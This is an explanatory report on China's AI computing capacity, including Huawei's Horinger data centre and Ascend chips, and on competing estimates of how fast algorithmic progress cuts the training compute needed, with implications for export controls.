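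China has plenty of electricity, so it can run less efficient chips that would be too expensive to power elsewhere. It also builds data centres quickly. In *China built an AI campus's first phase*, Linford (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis visit to a wind-powered site in Inner Mongolia, where the developer completed the first 120 megawatts within a year at about a fifth of the American cost.

Huawei's own site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, shows the limit of this strategy. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use. It combines this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site had about 113,000 Ascend chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres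 in China, yet it has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The operating buildings have 170 megawatts of power for computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.25 for a large cluster of actual H100s. Cheap electricity can offset the higher power use, but not the shortage of chips. All the Ascend chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would not be enough to match Colossus 2, which has more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

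### Running models and training them

Running a model on Chinese chips is easier than training one, because a company can divide its users among many small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep running. Huawei has also designed separate chips for the two stages of answering a question. The 950PR is for processing the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT is for generating the answer, and it has faster memory because it must reread much of the model for each new word fragment.

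In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). SemiAnalysis had earlier found that Western hardware still produced most of DeepSeek's output. The new statement doesn't show that this has reversed, but DeepSeek is now using Huawei's chips to serve paying customers, which is a harder test than a demonstration.

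In training, thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results, and one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. Training also depends heavily on software. Developers have spent years improving CUDA, the software they use to program Nvidia's chips, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

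That failure may say more about 2025 than about the future. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters, or weights, on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If those chips were as powerful as the 910C and ran at 30% of their peak speed for 90 days, they could do

50,000 × 0.76 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10^25 operations

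This is just below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Horinger could do about twice as much if Huawei gave the whole site to one developer. Chinese hardware can therefore support very large training runs if the software works reliably, but it can't support many at once or match what an American company could do with Colossus 2.

Chinese developers will probably keep choosing Nvidia chips for training while they can get them. In an analysis of Chinese hardware, Epoch AI describes the software as buggy and poorly documented, but expects developers to train on Chinese chips at extra cost when Western ones are hard to find. The new restrictions on renting chips abroad may push more developers to train on Chinese ones, and their complaints would help Huawei fix its CANN software.

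### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

Opponents of the controls often argue that the controls pushed China to build its own industry. Fouquet also says excessive restrictions may lead Chinese companies to invest more in their own technology. China has spent heavily. Its third national chip fund, launched in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than either of the earlier two. Huawei finances Chinese lithography companies and presses SMIC to use their machines.

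The controls have also given Huawei customers. Before the controls, Chinese developers had little reason to put up with the company's CANN software. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Beijing has added to this demand by limiting purchases of Nvidia chips, even after Washington approved them. For example, it withheld permission to buy 600,000 H200s.

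The most famous piece of evidence is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in August 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. It shows that the controls of October 2022 didn't stop SMIC, though it can't show that they caused the breakthrough. SMIC had already reached 7 nanometres in 2022, and designing a leading chip takes a year or more, but many people took the phone as proof that the controls had failed or backfired.

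Self-reliance was Chinese policy long before then. The government launched its first national chip fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. The EUV project and the campaign to recruit foreign chip experts date from about 2019. The project is weaker evidence for defenders of the controls because it may have been a response to earlier American restrictions. Washington had begun pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Beijing's later limits on Nvidia imports are also ambiguous. It might have imposed them even without the controls to protect Huawei, or the controls might have convinced it that American suppliers were too risky.

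Controls on chips affect Huawei differently from controls on the machines that make them. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but it already has more than it can supply. Huawei needs memory and better processors, and the controls on machines make both harder to produce. Three people familiar with the EUV project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China for years and constrained Huawei's advanced chip production.

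Without those restrictions, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019. AI Frontiers argues that it would by now be the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. That may be too confident, since Intel and Samsung have had EUV machines for years and still trail TSMC badly. But SMIC would almost certainly be making more and better chips than it does today. China's chip industry would be stronger as a result, but also more dependent on Dutch machines.

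The machine controls probably help Chinese toolmakers. Companies that SMIC might once have ignored now have a customer, state money and much of Huawei's attention. If Low and colleagues are roughly right, most of the benefit in lithography will come in the 2030s, well after the years when the controls reduce China's chip output the most.

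## How fast is the computing power needed for a given capability falling?

Developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability, because they keep finding better training methods and data. Most estimates of the fall are between twofold and twentyfold a year, and one is as high as sixtyfold.

The rate matters because, as methods improve, the same number of chips can produce better models. The 760 or so H100s that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a new licence can do about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations today. The requirement would fall to what those chips can do in 90 days after about three and a half years if it falls threefold a year, 20 months if it falls tenfold a year, and 11 months if it falls sixtyfold a year.

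### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express an improvement in training as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given result. If the old method needed 10^24 operations and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^23, the gain is 4. The developer can use less compute to get the same result, or use the full 10^24 operations to get a model that would have taken four times as much compute under the old method. The result may be a certain loss (the prediction error that scaling laws describe) or a score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

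If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, it halves every

12 × ln 2 / ln g months

If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it halves every 7.6 months. At a tenfold annual rate it halves every 3.6 months, and at a sixtyfold rate every two months. Over three years, the threefold rate reduces the computing power needed 27-fold, and the sixtyfold rate reduces it 216,000-fold.

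The term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, because most estimates include every improvement that doesn't come from extra compute, and better training data is a large part of those improvements.

### The main estimates

Most discussions start from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They compared the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts, then fitted a scaling law that treats better methods as extra compute that grows exponentially over time. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months (as restated in Tadepalli's 2026 *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). They put the reduction over the whole period at 22,000-fold, which averages about 2.5-fold a year over 11 years. People usually round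 this up to three.

Loss on a standard text isn't what users care about, and individual benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores 50% when the two are equal. They then related capability to training compute:

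capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each generation at several sizes with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same yearly improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

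That answer depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations imply a rate of four or five. Llama 3.1 implies about 20 because its k is lower, so better methods have to account for more of the improvement. Ho and Denain's team had no good explanation for the difference, and their estimates range from 1 to 50.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimated only how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls after a model first reaches it. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks. At each score level, he drew a line through the models that set successive records for low compute between March 2023 and September 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score level, and the weighted average across levels was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

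The estimated rate of decline varies by capability level, from twofold a year to 30,000-fold. The highest rate is for models that scored at least 45. The company xAI reached that level first with Grok 3, using an unusually large amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less. That difference is too large to come from a week's progress in training methods. Without that level, Scher's weighted average would be about 25-fold a year. He expected a twentyfold fall over the following year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold, so the number in his title is well above his best guess.

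One pair of models makes his result easier to believe. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on tests with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to the compute needed falling fortyfold in a year. But it also wrote much longer answers, so it cost more to run.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running AI models to reach a given score on science and mathematics tests fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Cheaper hardware and fiercer competition account for some of this. To reduce the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and run for customers, so sellers can't charge much above cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a reduction of about threefold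 a year.

| Estimate | What fell | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Training compute for a given loss | About 3× | About 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for a given capability | About 6× | About 5 months |
| Scher | Least training compute to match a score already reached | 16× to 57× | 2 to 3 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running a model with a given score, after adjustments | About 3× | About 8 months |

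The first and last rows agree mostly by chance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, argues that running costs have fallen mainly because of distillation, in which companies train small models on the outputs of large ones. The small model is cheap to run, but its developer still needed the large one to train it.

### Why the estimates differ by more than tenfold

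Scher's rate is so high partly because catching up is easier than leading. A follower knows that the goal is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's performance with about 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if the compute used to train the original is left out. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so the Rosetta Stone team excluded the distilled models it could identify. That choice is better for predicting how fast the frontier moves. Scher kept them, reasoning that followers will normally have existing models to learn from, which makes his rate better for predicting how fast a capability spreads.

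The estimates also cover different parts of training. Ho's 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its data end in 2023. The later studies capture some of the gains from post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at about tenfold on some difficult benchmarks. Including that gain would make the estimated fall in training compute faster, but these models also use far more computation for each answer.

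The estimates also have statistical problems. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so a few models can determine a whole trend line. Ho's 2024 paper also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that laboratories with more compute may also have better methods, so it is hard to tell whether compute or methods improved their models. Ho accepts that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than his paper's estimate. With updated data, the 95% range around the paper's threefold rate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

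Most of these studies also assume that a better method gives the same gain at every scale. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this assumption experimentally.

### Rebuilding a decade of progress

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, which replace one part of a modern system with an older version and measure how much more compute the system needs. They ran these experiments on a tiny Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million weights.

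Most of the parts mattered little. A newer formula for how strongly each artificial neuron responds gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changing where the network rescales its internal numbers gave a 1.87-fold gain, one of the largest. The choice of schedule for slowing learning during training made a difference of less than 5%. Papers introducing such inventions tended to report larger gains than later comparisons did.

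The gains were smaller still in combination. If they had multiplied, as researchers usually assume, the complete modern system would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the networks used before the Transformer, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Replacing parts one at a time can exaggerate their importance. Gundlach and Fogelson's team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

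The team then included published estimates of the gains from three things it hadn't tested: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only some sections of the network handle each piece of text, 3-fold for better datasets, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into fragments. This brought the total gain to about 76-fold, still roughly 290 times smaller than Ho's historical estimate.

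### Gains that grow with scale

To explain the gap, the MIT team trained both Transformers and the older LSTM networks at a range of sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a Transformer can compare many words with each other at once. For each type, the team fitted the lowest loss it could reach with compute C:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

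The 1.9 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, and A is a constant. The exponent α was about 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for Transformers built like the early ones. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer grows as the Transformer's compute, C, to the power 0.089/0.067, or 1.33. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.33, roughly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. The smaller inventions of later years raised the Transformer's exponent only slightly, to 0.093.

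The switch from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance between model size and data also matters more at large scale. The MIT researchers calculated this effect from Hoffmann's formula, without training new models.

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a leading training run in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
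| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The total reconstructed gain is about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was developers getting more out of two old ones by building larger models. At 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by modern standards, the same inventions may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give. Using figures from the first version of the MIT paper, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that efficiency doubled about every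 seven months as training runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 operations. Almost all of that slower progress would have come from the switch to Transformers.

A single annual rate can also mislead, because it depends on the baseline. If developers trained ever-larger Transformers without changing the design, their efficiency would rise by about 63% a year measured against LSTMs, but not at all measured against an ordinary Transformer of the same size. Both measurements would be correct, but a forecaster would need the second to see that nobody had invented anything new.

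### A long extrapolation

The main weakness of the MIT study is that its models were small. The largest had about 29 million weights, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The study extrapolated the LSTM curve across more than five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 scale. That scale is based on the trend for notable models in general, and the largest runs are bigger still. They have now probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

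Small errors in an exponent become large over such a long extrapolation. When the team varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss it had measured at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Ho's 22,000 lies within that range, so the experiments don't rule it out. The paper's central estimate has also changed, from 6,930 in the first version, published in November 2025, to half that in the revision a year later.

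The comparison may have been unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune large Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also scale better than LSTMs in speech models, so the existence of the gap is more certain than its size.

Some of what the study left out would strengthen its conclusion. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as 2 at any scale, but Forethought cites two papers that found the gain growing with compute, one estimating sevenfold at 10^22 operations and the other twentyfold at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but if either is right, scale matters even more than the MIT team calculated. The study also leaves out post-training and everything invented after 2023. Its allowance for better data comes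 from other researchers' work, and the lack of its own measurement may be its most important omission.

### Better methods or better data?

Ho reviewed the subject for Epoch AI in February 2026 and doubted that algorithms alone could explain such large efficiency gains. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs have much in common. Ho thinks that better data and methods whose benefits depend on scale both contributed substantially, but he isn't sure that either can account for the size of the gains.

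Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the gains come mainly from better data. Developers once trained on whatever text they could collect from the web. They now filter it heavily, pay experts to write more and use existing models to generate examples of the tasks they want a new model to do. Companies wouldn't spend billions of dollars on data if it made little difference, but their spending is weak evidence that data reduces the compute needed for a given capability, since data can also teach a model skills that no amount of compute would have given it.

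Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of published model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest raised scores by 12, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest raised them by 3.7.

Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains from data and recipes would have given 44-fold, so the two kinds of improvement seem to overlap, much as the components did in the MIT ablations.

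Their result may not hold for large models. Choosing training text carefully helps a small model because it can learn only a limited amount. A large model can learn from more of the web, so strict filtering may leave too little text to train it on. Patel and Han also think that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing failures that never occur in small runs. An experiment with small models can't measure this benefit.

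*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* provides a small-scale check. A program called nanochat can train a model to match GPT-2 for $73, while training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. The essay attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. Its rough guesses for the other factors are eight from better data, five from better learning algorithms and two and a half from software tuned to the hardware. There is little doubt about their combined effect, which cut the cost about a hundredfold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

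### What rate should planners assume?

The lower end of the range is better supported. Even in Patel and Han's experiments, which leave out post-training and data generated by other models, the compute needed for a given score falls by more than a third each year. Ho's best guess for all training together is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, though he acknowledges that this guess is rough.

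The computing power needed to match an existing model could plausibly fall more than tenfold in a year. One commenter on Scher's post called his method unreliable but made a fairly similar forecast for one score level, a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year compared with Scher's twentyfold.

Policy papers use different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a rate of two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, uses threefold to sixtyfold. If the lower range rests on pre-training data that end in 2023, it is an unreliable basis for predicting when a follower will match today's models. Sixtyfold is a poor guide to progress at the frontier because Scher did not set out to measure that.

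Nobody outside the leading companies has measured the rate of efficiency progress at the scale of today's largest models, and there is too little public data on post-training to establish a trend. The rate also matters for whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. In Tadepalli's model of that question, it contributed more to the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

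The most important unknown for export controls is how fast a developer would improve if its compute stopped growing. The MIT results suggest it would improve much more slowly than the historical rates imply, because most past gains came with scale. But Ho observes that models improved in the year before his review although training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

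## Do efficiency gains help those short of chips or those with the most?

Better methods help both. They let developers with few chips build models that once took far more computing power, and developers with many chips build models that nobody could build before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. Which developers gain more depends on how evenly the methods spread, whether they work equally well at every scale, and how many chips it takes to discover them.

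### The access effect and the performance effect

In 2017, training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, so almost anyone could afford it. Pilz and colleagues include both cheaper chips and better methods in this access effect, because both let a developer do more with the same budget.

To show how access and performance improve together, Pilz and colleagues imagine a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a smaller company and an individual. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with a particular new capability. Each year, all three can train better models for the same money, so the biggest spender reaches the capability first, the smaller company later and the individual last. By then, the biggest spender is training much better models. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves to illustrate the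 logic and didn't fit them to data, so their model predicts the order in which the three reach the capability but not how far apart in time.

The biggest spender keeps its lead only while extra performance is still useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves almost no room for a lead. In other fields a very small lead can be worth a lot. For example, a slightly faster trading program can take most of the profit.

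Leading companies also tend to reinvest what they save. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that cheaper training usually causes companies "to spend more, not less, on training models". GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

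### How long a follower has to wait

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose the leader has G times the follower's training compute, both developers' compute grows g-fold a year, and better methods reduce the compute needed for any capability a-fold a year. When the leader first reaches a capability, the follower has 1/G of the compute it needs. A year later the follower's compute is g times larger and the requirement is a times smaller, so the shortfall has shrunk by a factor of g × a. The follower catches up with that capability after

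ln G / (ln g + ln a) years

The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Gaps of sevenfold and twelvefold are close to Rhodium Group's estimates for the United States and China, now and in 2027 under strict enforcement. National totals are only a loose guide to what individual developers have, so these results are an illustration and not a forecast:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Lag with a 7-fold gap | Lag with a 12-fold gap |
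|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 9 months | 12 months |
| 4-fold | 10-fold | 6 months | 8 months |
| None | 3-fold | 21 months | 27 months |

The lags in the first two rows are short because the follower's position improves 12-fold or 40-fold a year while its target stays fixed. In the first row, a gap ten times larger would add only 11 months. A follower that matches a leading model within a year may therefore have far less compute than the leader, which may already have a better model. A short lag is weak evidence that chips don't matter, but it isn't evidence that they do, since a follower with just as many chips could trail by nine months if it was slow to learn new methods.

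The calculation assumes that the gap in compute stays constant, that both developers have the same methods and that those methods help them equally. The lag changes greatly if the gap widens. Suppose controls froze the follower's compute while the leader's kept growing fourfold a year. If methods improved threefold a year, a follower that started with a seventh of the leader's compute would take 21 months to match the leader's current capability. It would match the capability the leader reaches a year from now about three years after the leader did, and the lag would keep growing by about 15 months a year. No control has come close to freezing China's compute, but the example shows why slowing a rival's growth can matter more than a single cut in its supply.

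### Secrets, copying and distillation

Developers had become more secretive about their methods by 2023. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but revealed almost nothing similar about GPT-4 four years later. Pilz and colleagues expect secret methods to spread through leaks, employees who change jobs and independent rediscovery. Until a method spreads, it gives its owner the same kind of advantage as extra chips. If methods improve threefold a year and the leader's methods are a year ahead, a sevenfold lead in compute has the effect of a 21-fold lead, and the nine-month lag grows to 15 months.

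Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a company with a tenth of the leader's compute might make up the difference. A method that helps everyone equally leaves the gap at tenfold, so the company needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader.

Followers can copy leaders' methods quickly. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, while knowing only the outline of its design. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders copy too, most easily when followers publish their work, as DeepSeek does. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to improve.

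Distillation favours the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it could make up for having several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If distillation makes the follower's compute three times as effective, the lag from a tenfold compute gap falls from 11 months to six, using the growth rates in the first row of the table. The benefit varies greatly by task. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a much smaller one with 1.5 billion weights, which scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model scored only 34%, compared with R1's 71.5%.

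*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to separate the effects of compute, shared methods and private methods. The study covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, to its training compute, release date and developer. It uses release dates to estimate the effect of improvements that all developers share, and differences between developers to estimate the effect of methods each company keeps private.

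Compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The training compute of the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while shared methods improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Methods mattered much more for weaker models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test fell 50-fold, with shared and private methods contributing about equally. Pilz and colleagues would predict this pattern, in which better methods give more developers access to older capabilities while those with the largest compute budgets develop new ones.

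The finding about the frontier depends heavily on two models, and the compute figures for large private models such as GPT-4.5 are outsiders' estimates. Compute remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues dropped those estimates. Their analysis leaves out reasoning models, which brought one of the largest recent improvements in methods. The results for individual companies are weaker still. DeepSeek appears to use compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and the study's coefficients imply that OpenAI uses it about ten times as efficiently as they do, but chance could explain either difference.

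### Methods that work better at scale

Some methods help a large developer more than a small one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with the most compute have gained the most from better algorithms, because the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute. On their fitted curves, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would have 14% more loss above the unavoidable minimum than the leader if both used the older LSTM networks, and 19% more if both used early Transformers.

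The estimate of the lag may also count some progress twice. It adds the historical gain from methods to the growth in compute, but part of that gain may have come from using the methods in larger training runs. If methods yield a twofold yearly gain instead of a threefold one, the lag in the first row of the table grows from nine months to 11.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide inventions into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. Using published results, they estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed 20- to 50-fold and mixture-of-experts designs 7- to 11-fold. They class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent inventions saved much less. A better way of encoding word order and a way of keeping a network's internal numbers in a stable range each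 reduced the compute needed about 1.7-fold.

Their own experiments give this division only weak support. They trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Two supposedly compute-dependent methods made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one about as efficient as before. The experiments did not include mixture-of-experts designs or compare the Transformer with older networks. A combination of three compute-independent methods produced a 3.5-fold efficiency gain in the smaller model but only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one. Those methods seem to depend on scale too, but in a way that favours developers with less compute.

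### Does finding new methods take chips?

A country short of chips could still lead in developing new methods if doing so took little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models they were based on. Working from the original research paper for each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in its experiments where he could, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

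Many innovations took surprisingly little computation to develop. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Together, those chips were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation to test, because they produce the same mathematical result more efficiently. But some of these needed many chips at once. The ZeRO paper, which introduced a method of dividing training among chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

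A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would a limit on total operations set at the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already.

But among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which a large Chinese company could still obtain.

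Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, because researchers mostly publish what worked. They also omit many of the later tests of whether an innovation worked in large models, and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, the researchers he studied had little reason to save compute. Under a strict limit, they might have run smaller experiments or abandoned bad ideas sooner.

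Company accounts suggest that the missing experiments could be very expensive. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about 10% of it on the final training of models it released. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and the generation of training data. Spending may overstate the experiments' share of computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run.

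A follower that can copy successful ideas should need fewer experiments than the leader. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. OpenAI also spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai on compute for research and development, so it could test many ideas that the other two couldn't afford to.

### Can researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Josephson, who worked with Sanderson on the study of compute-dependent methods, argues that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. He expects hardware controls to slow such breakthroughs without stopping progress. The Transformer, the most important advance on his list, fits this argument poorly, because eight modest chips were enough to invent it and show a large gain on translation tests.

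The shift from Kaplan's balance between model size and data to Chinchilla's is a better example. Kaplan's team got the balance wrong partly because its models were too small, and Hoffmann's team corrected it by training more than 400 models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without large clusters may discard it. Forethought argues that researchers with large clusters would need less skill to see such a method's value. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might need 100 times less compute than an LSTM.

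Tom Davidson replies to Josephson that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed as frontier-scale training runs have become rarer. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. This is a good reason to doubt that a university could keep up, but large Chinese companies can run experiments of that size, though fewer of them than the leading companies can.

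Economists measure whether researchers can make up for that disadvantage with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a company can largely replace compute with more researchers, or researchers with more compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of either eventually holds back research, however much the company has of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate it from

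ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

K is a company's research compute, H is its number of staff, w is their average wage and r is the price of compute. σ measures how strongly companies shift from people to chips as chips become cheaper relative to wages. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which means that researchers can readily substitute for chips.

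They then accounted for the need to run larger experiments as leading models grow. Compute became cheaper, but an experiment near the frontier became more expensive because it needed so much more compute. With this change, they estimated σ at about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't settle which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. Some forecasters assume an answer. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly because this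 simplifies the calculation.

The truth could easily lie between these extremes. Suppose the rate of discovery rises with the square root of research compute. A company with a fifth of the leader's compute and equally good researchers would then make discoveries at about 45% of the rate. This would be a serious handicap, although the company could partly make up for it by copying.

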